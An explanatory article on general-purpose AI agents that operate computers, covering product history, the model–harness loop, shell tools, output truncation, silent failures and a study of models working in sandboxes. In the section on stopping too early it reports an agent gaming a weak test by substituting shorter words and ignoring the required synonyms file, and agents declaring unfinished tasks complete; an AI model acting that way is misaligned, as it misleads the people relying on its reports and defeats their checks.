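# General-purpose AI agents that act through a computer

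## What these agents are and how they developed

A general-purpose computer agent is a language model that can operate a computer. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent runs commands, edits files, browses websites and operates applications until it has done the task or someone stops it. Companies began selling such systems to office workers in 2025 and 2026. Several started as tools for programmers, and others as experiments in having a model navigate websites.

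An employee back from a business trip might have forty photographs of receipts in a folder and an expense form to fill in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used almost exactly this job as an example when it launched its agent Cowork, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026). A chatbot without a computer can read the uploaded photographs, write out a table of dates, vendors and amounts, and explain how to get the table into a spreadsheet. The employee still has to copy the figures into the form, check the total and rename the image files to match.

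An agent starts by listing the files in the folder and reading the photographs. It writes a short program that enters the amounts in the form and adds them up, then opens the finished spreadsheet to check the total and saves it next to the receipts. If two photographs seem to show the same taxi ride, it can ask which one to keep. The employee gets back a completed form, which still needs checking.

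### The parts of the system

The language model, or model for short, is the part of the agent that interprets input, such as photographs of receipts, and determines the next step. It takes in text and images and produces text, but it cannot perform even a simple computer action, such as opening a folder, by itself. Developers count its input and output in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and usually charge by the token. The context window is the maximum amount of text and images, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. For example, forty photographs of receipts, the instructions and the record of the work so far must all fit within it.

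The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input, carries out or refuses each tool call, and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop continues until the model finishes the task or something stops it. An agent is a language model working in this kind of loop, though companies often use the word more loosely.

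These agents take many of their actions through a shell, a text interface for running programs and handling files by typing commands. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes one such session. Willison, a software developer, gave Cowork a folder of blog drafts and asked which recent, unpublished ones were closest to ready. Cowork first ran a shell command that found the 46 text files in the folder changed within the last ninety days. It then ran 44 searches of Willison's website to see which drafts had already appeared there, and recommended three drafts. Willison was pleased with the answer, although one of the three, a set of upgrade instructions, had already appeared in a software manual that Cowork had not checked.

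The execution environment is the computer, real or virtual, on which the agent's actions take effect. It may be the employee's own laptop or a machine in a data center. A sandbox is an execution environment with enforced limits on the files, programs and networks it can reach. If the sandbox holds only the receipts folder, a badly written command can damage the receipts but not the employee's tax records. Willison guessed from the file path in that first command that Cowork was running in a sandbox, and later established that the application starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on the user's Mac.

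### What makes an agent general-purpose

A company could build an expense assistant with three functions: reading a receipt, adding a line to the form, and submitting the form. However good its language model was, the assistant could do only what its makers had foreseen. It could not convert a hotel bill from yen at that day's rate, or extract one receipt from a twelve-page scan, unless someone had added a function for it.

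A general-purpose agent has an open set of actions rather than a fixed menu. It can use a shell to run the programs on its machine, and it can write new ones when none fits. It can also work through the screen, using software that people operate with windows and buttons. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic said it was teaching the model "general computer skills" instead of making specific tools for individual tasks, so that the model could use the standard software that people use.

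"General" here refers to the range of actions an agent can take, and an agent with a very wide range can still do many things badly. The range also depends on users and employers, who decide which files and accounts an agent may reach, and on outside companies, which can refuse to deal with it. For example, TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that Amazon has blocked shopping attempts by Meta's agent Muse on the grounds that Muse failed to identify itself properly.

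By this measure a coding agent is already general. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works through the shell. Willison had for some time called it a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", because it can do almost any computer task by running code and commands if the user knows how to ask. He found that Cowork added little to Claude Code beyond a less intimidating interface and a preconfigured sandbox. A coding agent therefore differs from a general-purpose one mostly in product design, including its default settings, its intended user, and whether that user needs to know what a terminal is.

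Unlike a chatbot, an agent carries out the steps of a task itself. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes this from the user's side. The user gives Claude access to a folder, Claude makes a plan and works through it, and the user can add more tasks without waiting for a reply. Many products now combine both, so the same application may answer one request in words and carry out the next on a computer.

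### Two lines of development

The agents of 2026 developed from systems that wrote commands and systems that clicked on screens. An early example of the first kind was Code Interpreter, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT subscribers in 2023. The model wrote Python programs and ran them on a machine that OpenAI hosted. It could, for example, turn a table of expenses into a spreadsheet with totals. But it ran only Python, and users had to upload and download every file themselves.

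Anthropic introduced the other approach, screen control, on October 22, 2024, when it released a test version of a feature called computer use. Claude could now operate software as a person does, by looking at the display and sending clicks and keystrokes. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, noted that, unlike with Code Interpreter, developers had to provide the computer themselves and send the model screenshots of it. The results were modest. On OSWorld, a test of how well AI models use a computer, Anthropic reported that Claude scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when it had more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%. Claude also had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming.

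OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which filled out forms and placed orders in a browser running in the cloud, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 22.0% for Anthropic's and 72.4% for people. On WebArena, a collection of website tasks, it reported 58.1% for the model and 78.2% for people.

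In March 2025 the startup Butterfly Effect opened Manus to invited users. Its launch video showed the agent screening résumés and analyzing stocks on its own, and invitation codes were soon changing hands for large sums. (Meta agreed to buy the company that December. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus is independent again.)

Agents could not complete a whole office task by clicking alone or by running commands alone. With a command, an agent can add up forty receipts and write them into a spreadsheet in a moment, while an agent limited to a mouse pointer has to fill in the cells one at a time. But if the employer accepts expenses only through a website that has no interface for other software, the agent has to click.

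OpenAI had run into a version of this problem. It explained in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that Operator was poor at analysis and long reports, while deep research, its feature for searching the web and writing up the findings, could not navigate interactive websites. Users kept giving Operator jobs that suited deep research better. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined both sets of abilities on one virtual computer. The agent had a browser that it operated by sight, a second browser for plain text, and a terminal, the window in which a shell runs. It could download a file from a website, change it with a command, and look at the result in the browser. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, letting the agent edit the spreadsheet files directly raised its score from 35.3% to 45.5%, still below the 71.3% that people scored.

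The product had less impact than its design might suggest. By January 2026, Willison was describing it as "mostly forgotten". Journalists who tried the similar agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, found that tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

The merger that lasted began with coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, and OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, a few weeks later. Anthropic had expected developers to write code with Claude Code. They did, and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else", which persuaded the company to build Cowork. OpenAI completed the merger in April 2026 with *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), an update that let Codex, which had worked through the shell, also see, click and type in the applications on a user's Mac.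 OpenAI did this partly because some applications have no interface through which other software can use them.

### From Cowork to always-on agents

Two releases around the turn of 2026 brought these agents to people who do not program. One was OpenClaw, which a single developer, Peter Steinberger, first published in November 2025 as a way to reach an agent through WhatsApp. It is a free harness that runs on the user's own computer, uses an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps. On January 30, 2026, Steinberger announced the project's present name, its third in a week. In the announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), he also reported that more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project. Admirers called it "AI with hands", a phrase repeated in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

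Anthropic launched Cowork on January 12, at first only for subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, describes it as a general-purpose agent that reads, changes and creates files on a user's computer. Within a month, Anthropic extended it to all paid plans and to Windows. Shares of American and European software companies fell sharply when Anthropic added plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026).

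OpenAI responded in April with *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), which offered companies agents that run on Codex in the cloud and that a whole team can share. ChatGPT Work followed on July 9. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presented it as Codex technology for a wider audience and noted that many people already used Codex for work outside software. On a desktop computer, ChatGPT Work can use local files, a built-in browser and screen control. It can also run tasks on a schedule, and OpenAI says it can work on a project for hours.

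In *OpenAIs neuer Büro-Agent*, Frischholz tried the new ChatGPT Work application for the German site ComputerBase and noticed that its opening question had changed from what was on the user's mind to what the user wanted done. The application also made familiar mistakes when asked for an overview of the site's current AI news, leaving out at least one story and getting the dates of two others wrong.

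All of these products normally start work when the user makes a request or at times the user has scheduled. An always-on agent keeps its computer and its responsibilities between requests and can start work without being asked. OpenAI's version, called dots, appeared on September 29, 2026. Each dot has a cloud computer that its owner can open at any time to see what it is doing, Riley reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), and with permission it can also work on the owner's laptop. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help and can read the owner's connected applications but not change anything in them. In one case, a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. OpenAI supplied that example, so it shows the intended use but not how often dots work this well.

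Others had the idea before OpenAI. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, compared dots to OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse. Meta had released Muse in the United States three weeks earlier, on September 8. Muse is a personal agent with a dedicated cloud computer, and Riley reported that most uses are free. Microsoft, which sells to offices, unveiled its own agent, Copilot Cowork, soon after Anthropic's plug-ins appeared.

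Kurian (2026), who heads Google's cloud business, introduced the Gemini agent on October 8 in *Gemini at Work 2026*. The agent is for enterprise customers, according to Li (2026) in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*. Hale (2026), in *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, described it as always on and reported that these agents will have their own Gmail accounts.

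## How the model and the computer work together

Cowork, ChatGPT Work and OpenClaw look different to their users, but the same loop between model and harness drives all of them.

### One round of the loop

Before the first round, the harness assembles everything the model will read. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does this. The input begins with general instructions and a description of each tool, including its name, its purpose and the values it accepts. Codex then adds a message about which folders it may change and when it must ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder and the type of shell. The user's request comes last. Even when the request is a single line, the model receives a long input.

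In pseudocode, the loop is short:

```
record = instructions + tool descriptions + facts about the machine + request

repeat:
    reply = model(record)               # the model only writes text
    add reply to record
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the rules allow it:
            result = run it, with a time limit and an output cap
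        else:
            result = a refusal, with the reason
        add result to record
    if steps, time or cost exceed the limit:
        stop and report an unfinished task
```

The model writes tool calls but never executes anything itself, so a call has no effect on the computer until the harness acts on it. The harness can therefore check, change or refuse every action. Once it runs a command, though, the effects are the same as if a person had typed it. According to *From model to agent*, OpenAI's engineering account of the system (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), models learn to write tool calls during training, from examples of tools in use and their effects.

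The loop normally ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, such as an announcement that the report is ready. The loop does not check whether that message is true. The harness can also end the loop when the agent reaches its limit on steps, time or money, which may leave the task unfinished.

The record grows with every round, and Codex sends all of it each time. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call contains about 100,000 tokens, and the first hundred calls total about five million. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. Caching reduces the computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier work for the unchanged part of the input. This works only if the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one, so Codex adds to the record instead of editing it where possible. If the user switches folders midway, for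 example, Codex appends a message about the new folder and keeps the old message. The Codex team once introduced a bug that listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. When the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one, a process called compaction.

### The shell tool

In March 2026 Xu and colleagues described how OpenAI had added a shell tool to the Responses API, the interface developers use to access its models. OpenAI has trained GPT-5.2 and later models to propose shell commands. The commands run in a container, an isolated group of programs that shares the core of its host's operating system. Code Interpreter runs only Python programs, but the shell tool also lets the model search text, request data from other services, run programs in Go or Java, and start a web server.

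With the hosted version, OpenAI's service acts as the harness. It assembles the input, receives one or more commands from the model, forwards them to the container, and passes the output back. Developers can also run the commands on their own machines, but then they have to supply the harness. In a sample exchange in Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API*, the model sends the command `ls -l`, which lists files, with a two-minute time limit and a maximum output length of 4,096. The harness returns whatever the command printed, any error text, and the exit code, a number that indicates how the program ended. Zero normally means success.

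OpenAI's service streams output to the model while the command is still running. The model can then wait for more, run another command, or finish. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, Claude receives output only when the developer's application returns it in the next request.

The two companies also differ in how they handle several commands requested at once. OpenAI's service can run them at the same time in separate sessions, which suits independent jobs such as searching three folders. Anthropic tells developers to run them in order in one session. This is slower, but a later command can use a file that an earlier one created or the folder it switched to.

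A single command can print far more text than the model needs. With OpenAI's tool, the model sets an output limit for each command, and the service enforces it by keeping the beginning and end of the output and marking where it removed text. This is a sensible default because the first lines often show what the program was doing and the last lines often contain the total or the error.

### Why data belongs in files

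Output caps don't limit the data a developer puts in the initial prompt. Xu and colleagues advise against pasting in whole tables. They recommend placing the data in the container, as files or in a database such as SQLite, and describing the columns to the model so it can retrieve the rows it needs.

An agent can use far fewer tokens by querying a table than by reading all of it. Suppose a sales table has 50,000 rows of 20 tokens each. The whole table takes 1,000,000 tokens, which the harness would have to send again in every round. A query that returns 12 rows adds about 240 tokens, roughly 4,000 times fewer. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends the same approach and gives the example of an agent that filters a 10,000-row spreadsheet with code so that only five rows reach the model.

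Now suppose that the user asks which products had falling sales this quarter and wants a short report. The table is in a file, `sales.csv`, with columns for the date, quarter, product and revenue. An agent might issue these commands:

```
# Round 1: look at the data
ls -lh
head -n 5 sales.csv
wc -l sales.csv

# Round 2: load the table into a database
sqlite3 sales.db ".import --csv sales.csv sales"

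# Round 3: check the loaded data
sqlite3 sales.db "SELECT quarter, COUNT(*), MIN(date), MAX(date)
  FROM sales GROUP BY quarter"

# Round 4: find the products whose sales fell
sqlite3 sales.db "SELECT product,
    SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q2' THEN revenue ELSE 0 END) AS q2,
    SUM(CASE WHEN quarter = 'Q3' THEN revenue ELSE 0 END) AS q3
  FROM sales GROUP BY product HAVING q3 < q2 ORDER BY q3 - q2"

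# Round 5: run a report program the agent has just written
python3 write_report.py && cat report.md
```

The first three commands do not depend on each other, so the harness can run them together. They show the files in the folder, the column names with a few sample rows, and a count of 50,001 lines, including the heading. The third round shows the dates each quarter covers and should account for all 50,000 rows. The fourth round totals the revenue for each product and returns the 12 that declined, with the largest fall first.

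In the last round, the report program takes its figures directly from the database, so the model does not have to retype them. The `&&` makes the second command run only after the first has succeeded. If the agent sent the two commands separately and the harness ran both at once, the second might print an old report.

With this method, the model never reads most of the table, so it cannot notice anything its queries leave out. For example, if the company renamed a product in July, the old name will appear among the declining products and the new name will look like a successful new product. A person scrolling through the table might have spotted the renaming.

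### Errors the model cannot see

Agents usually recover when a command visibly fails. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.6 working through a shell in ServiceNow, a business software platform, and found similar rates of command errors in successful and failed tasks. The agent generally recovered from individual failures. In *Shell*, OpenAI tells developers to preserve the output of failed commands so that the model can work out what to do next.

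Errors that produce no message are much harder for agents to notice. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, terminal tasks and science. When agents noticed their first mistake, it was usually because the computer had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven. Most of the runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so current agents may well do better.

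It is less clear how much a better harness can help. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in their review of agent design, *Externalization in LLM Agents*, that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the software around the model. But Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under all four harnesses they compared, and concluded that recovery depended on the task and the feedback from the environment. The two conclusions are compatible if the harness improves that feedback.

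Truncating a program's output can remove feedback the model needs. Suppose the import in round 2 prints thousands of harmless warnings about empty cells, with one line in the middle about rows it could not load. An excerpt of the beginning and end would omit that line. Keeping only the beginning is riskier because many programs print the decisive error last, yet the sample code in Anthropic's documentation keeps just the first 100 lines. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined seven agent frameworks and found one that kept the first 500 characters, one that deleted the middle of anything over 20,000, and three that did not truncate output at all, letting it fill the context window. In its experiment with a faulty truncation routine, the agent lost the results of 40% of its calls and made 68 calls instead of 53.

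A safer design saves the full output to a file and gives the model a preview and the file's location. Claude Code does this for successful commands that print more than about 30,000 characters, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. For failed commands, it returns only an excerpt of about 10,000 characters from the beginning and end, and doesn't save a file. If the explanation for the failure was in the middle, the agent has to run the command again and save the output itself.

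The wording of the notice also seems to matter. *TurnCost* (2026) looked at 518 truncated results in coding runs. When the harness added advice, such as how to narrow a search, the agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after a bare notice. Only 50 results had the bare notice, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Fewer than 1% of all results were truncated. It is still unknown whether a smaller cap makes agents worse. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tried to test this but had saved too little of the output to establish whether the cap ever took effect.

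The import in round 2 normally prints nothing when it succeeds, and a model could mistake the empty result for a failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness return a message such as "(completed with no output)".

### Commands that hang

A program may stop to ask for a password or for permission to overwrite a file. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shell tools do not support these prompts, so the program can wait forever. In Anthropic's sample design, the harness keeps one shell open for the whole task and prints a unique line after each command to mark the end of its output. If a command never finishes, that line never appears and the session stays blocked.

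The remedy is to give the command a deadline. When it passes, the sample harness kills the shell and everything the command started, opens a new shell, and returns an error to the model. The agent loses its current folder and any programs it had running. OpenAI advises developers to also return whatever the command printed before the deadline, which may well include the question it was waiting for someone to answer.

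Killing a command that is only slow wastes the work it has done. Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, or up to ten if the model sets a longer limit, and then usually moves it to the background. The model receives a task number and the location of the output file, and can carry on with other work. Anthropic says that in unattended sessions, Claude Code normally stops such a command after another 30 minutes.

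A timeout message can be wrong. The harness built for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running, finished its work, and held up the agent for 45 seconds. An agent that trusts such a message may repeat an action that has already happened, which is harmless for a search but harmful for a payment.

Sometimes the model gets stuck as well. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes an agent that recognized that its terminal was waiting for more input, but kept sending the same sequence of interrupt keys until its time ran out. A harness can count identical calls and stop the run sooner, but it can't work out what the model should try instead.

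### Wrong beliefs about the machine

The model's only information about the machine comes from the record, which can be out of date or incomplete. Similar tools also differ in what they keep between commands. Anthropic's bash tool keeps the same shell open, so a setting made in one command still applies to the next. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so such settings are lost. The current folder can carry over, but Claude Code resets it if the agent moves outside the permitted folders, and adds a line about this to the result. Without that line, an agent might save its sales report in one folder and look for it in another.

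Files can change too, for instance when the user corrects the report while the agent is working on it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code makes an edit only if the passage the agent wants to replace matches the file exactly. The passage must also occur only once, unless the agent asks to replace every copy. An agent with an outdated version of the passage gets an error and has to read the file again. But some changes go unreported. If the user has set a memory limit on Linux and a command exceeds it, the operating system kills the command, but the result includes no mention of the limit, so the agent could easily blame its own program.

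In Rahman and colleagues' data, mistakes about tools and the environment made up 6.9% of the total, but three-quarters of them were new errors rather than consequences of earlier ones. Mistakes were also more likely right after another mistake. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. Hard tasks probably account for some of that difference, since they produce more mistakes of every kind.

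The harness can report facts about the machine, but the model has to judge what they mean for the task. If the sales export stopped on September 12, every command in the example would still succeed, but the query would compare a full quarter with an incomplete one, and many healthy products would seem to be in decline. The check in round 3 would show the last date, but the model would still have to recognize that the data was incomplete.

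### Stopping too early

An agent that misses the date problem will write a tidy report and say that it has finished. This is typical of failed runs. In more than four-fifths of the software and terminal failures that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to automatic tests, which catch coding errors that the agent has overlooked, but a sales report usually has no such tests.

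*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) found something similar on websites. Agents that read pages as text were nearly always able to act. The paper classified 75% of their failures as belief failures, and these agents usually stopped before finishing the task. Allowing them more steps would probably not help, since they end their runs themselves. The paper suggests having the agent reread the website's state before it declares the task done.

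A harness can enforce a check like this by running a test before accepting the model's final message and, if the test fails, returning the result to the loop. For the sales report, it could confirm that the file opens, that its totals match the database, and that both quarters are complete. Someone has to choose these tests in advance, and a weak test is easy to pass. In one *Terminal-World* task, an agent fixed a document's layout by swapping in shorter words, ignoring the file of synonyms it was supposed to use.

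Another approach is to run the task several times and have a second model choose the best attempt. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to make this choice. With five attempts per task, Scout raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On a set of software repairs the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Repeated attempts multiply the cost, and they require an environment where failed attempts have no lasting effects.

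## Why a computer helps with tasks that are not programming

The sales report needed a computer because its data was in a file. It is less obvious why a computer would help with a mathematics problem or a medical question, which a model can answer in words. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave seven models the same questions with and without a computer in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026). They first published the paper in January 2026 and have since revised some of its figures.

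### The experiment

Commercial agents such as Claude Code and Manus combine a computer with many other features, which makes it hard to tell what the computer itself contributes. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a simple setup. The model worked in a Linux container with Python and a few scientific libraries. Its three tools were a shell, a file editor, and a command to finish. It could use the internet and install more software, and it had up to 100 rounds of the agent loop to write its answer to a file. Without the computer, the same model answered in a single reply. On most tasks, that reply and a whole run with the computer had the same limit of roughly 65,000 tokens.

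The questions covered six subjects. The mathematics test was the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 competition problems that each model attempted 16 times. There were also 650 undergraduate physics problems, 450 multiple-choice chemistry questions and 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Another test had 100 questions about sets of documents that averaged about 100,000 tokens. The last test, instruction following, had 300 writing tasks with precise rules that a program could check.

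### Three abilities

Cheng and colleagues identify three abilities that a computer adds: fetching outside resources, managing files, and running code.

One chemistry task gave only the names of compounds and asked about their properties, which depend on molecular structure. The model tried to install a chemistry library, but the library clashed with other software in the container. The model then installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures, and by the eighteenth round it had a structure to work from.

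Access to files helped the model with a question about long industry reports. The model listed the documents, searched them for "infringement", and read about forty lines around one of the matches. It then wrote a program to collect every sentence that mentioned both an infringement and an industry. As with the sales table, most of the text never entered the context window.

In the example of running code, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history with exactly the same number of characters and no words in common. This is very hard for a model that produces text token by token and cannot measure it. The model used a short program to find that its first three sentences had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and that two of them shared the word "the". It then wrote a second program that tried combinations of prepared phrases and found 363 sets of sentences that satisfied both rules.

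The models used these abilities differently from subject to subject. Excluding the weakest model, they ran calculations in 43.4% of rounds in mathematics and fetched outside resources in 18.4% of rounds in chemistry. A computer also lets a model produce things other than text. In separate demonstrations, agents made an interactive map for a trip to Tokyo, a conference poster, an 11-second birthday video and a piano piece. The researchers acknowledge that the video was simple and the music lacked expression.

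### Gains and losses

Each cell in this table shows a model's percentage score without the computer, then with it. The subjects are ordered from the largest average gain, in mathematics, to a small average loss, in biomedicine.

| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Instruction following | Chemistry | Long documents | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 37.0 → 38.0 |
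| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 55.8 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 60.3 → 74.7 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 73.0 → 61.3 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 26.2 → 28.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 65.0 → 68.7 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 40.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 26.0 → 41.5 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 34.7 → 40.3 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 14.4 → 18.2 |
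| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 9.4 |

The computer usually helped the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons, and in 32 of 36 without Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. But only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved in all six subjects, so the paper's claim that strong models "consistently benefit" from the computer is overstated. The claim is also partly circular, because the paper defines strong models as those that do better with the computer.

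Many of the gains are also small. GPT-5's gain in chemistry is about two questions out of 450, which could easily be chance. Its gain in mathematics is much larger in percentage terms, but is only about three of the 30 problems. Its loss in biomedicine is 34 questions out of 500. Physics was the only subject in which all seven models improved.

The paper's revisions show how much a gain can depend on the score without the computer. In the January version, *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence*, using the computer raised Qwen3-Coder's mathematics score by 24.2 points, from 17.9 to 42.1. The revised gain is 15.5 points, almost entirely because the score without the computer is higher. Qwen3-4B's score on long documents originally fell from 30.8 to 5.8 with the computer, but now rises slightly. The physics scores changed for every model, but the five larger models' other scores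 stayed the same.

### Why a computer can make answers worse

The medical questions mostly test knowledge and need little calculation, so it is not surprising that the computer helped less. It is harder to explain why GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 did worse with the computer than without it.

The instructions are one possible cause. The prompt for the computer version told models to write and run code and "DO NOT just think about the answer". It also prohibited programs that just contained the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. A model that could have given the right diagnosis directly might therefore have had to invent a calculation to reach it. The experiment changed the instructions along with the computer, so it cannot separate their effects. The wording may matter a good deal, because *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy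 where a program could answer the question, but also made comparisons between pairs more sensitive to how the prompt was worded.

Outside information can mislead a model too. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model replaced a correct value from memory with a wrong one from a web search, and others in which the search found nothing and the model gave up on an answer it might have known. In a small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet's numerical estimates by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. Search did particularly badly on health data. Misleading outside information probably doesn't fully explain the medical losses, though, since the stronger models that Cheng and colleagues tested fetched outside resources in only 4.3% of their rounds on those questions.

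Tools can also make a model less accurate on questions that are easy for it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) sorted school mathematics problems by how often each model solved them without tools. On the easy problems, tools lowered Gemini 3's score from 98.0% to 86.5% and GPT-5.2's from 99.3% to 95.0%. On the hard ones, tools raised Gemini 3's score from 11.9% to 62.9% and GPT-5.2's from 11.2% to 17.0%. The sorting exaggerates both effects, because a model that did unusually well or badly on a problem tends to score closer to its average the next time, with or without tools.

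Even an unused tool can make a model's answers worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six mostly older models simple questions and offered each a related but unneeded tool. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could identify an anemometer, which measures wind speed, but when offered a weather lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models lost almost no accuracy, and a shell isn't limited to one narrow purpose, so the problem may be smaller for agents with a full computer.

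### Token costs

Putting long documents in files helped mainly by reducing token use, and accuracy barely changed. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder's average fell eightfold, from about 103,000 tokens per question to 13,000. The three other models whose token use they measured used 3.6 to 6.5 times fewer. The average score of all seven models on long documents rose from 47.6 to 49.6, though Qwen3-Coder's score fell slightly.

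On the other five subjects, models usually used more tokens with the computer. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 3,600 tokens per chemistry question without it and 22,000 with it. Excluding the long-document questions, the computer increased total token use by 17% for MiniMax-M2 and almost sixfold for Qwen3-Coder. The paper's overall savings of 16% to 51% therefore depend on a mix of tasks in which one question in six requires reading about 100,000 tokens.

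These totals also seem to count each token only once, but a harness resends the growing record every round. The stronger models averaged 27 rounds on long documents. A customer who paid full price for every repeated token could lose the whole saving, so the saving depends largely on the provider's discount for cached input. *PRO-LONG* (2026) is more informative here because it compares billed tokens. Its agents kept a log of their moves while playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. They scored within two to four points of the strongest earlier harness at 4.2 to 5.8 times lower cost.

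### Training a weak model to use the computer

Qwen3-4B did badly partly because it made little use of the computer. It averaged 23.7 rounds per task, compared with 12.6 for the other models, but used each of the three abilities in fewer than 3% of those rounds.

Cheng and colleagues tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They used ordinary reading tasks that involved no programming, based on encyclopedias, fiction, news and exams. They put the reading material in files, splitting long texts across several files and hiding short ones among unrelated documents. The model had to find the right material and save its answer, and it was rewarded only for the quality of that answer.

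After training, Qwen3-4B needed only 7.0 rounds on average, and it did better with the computer than without it in all six subjects. Its mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5 to 53.3, and its chemistry score from 49.3 to 63.3. Training on the same tasks without a computer raised that mathematics score to only 33.1, and training with a computer but with the reading material in the prompt raised it to 37.7. Having to search for the material seems to have taught the model something useful beyond reading tasks.

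The benefits were less consistent across tasks for Qwen3-Coder, which could already use a computer well. Its score on long documents rose from 23.9 to 36.1, but it gained only 1.2 points in mathematics and lost 2.3 in instruction following.

The researchers also argue that the training improves answers given without a computer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Qwen3-4B gained 5.0 points in mathematics but no more than 2.0 in any other subject. Qwen3-Coder gained about four points in both mathematics and biomedicine and lost 3.0 in instruction following. Training with the computer gave Qwen3-Coder better unaided answers than ordinary training on the same tasks in three subjects, and worse ones in the other three. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check their work, because phrases such as "let's verify" became more common in their replies. The count rose from 20 to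 37 per reply for Qwen3-4B, but a model can write such a phrase without checking anything.

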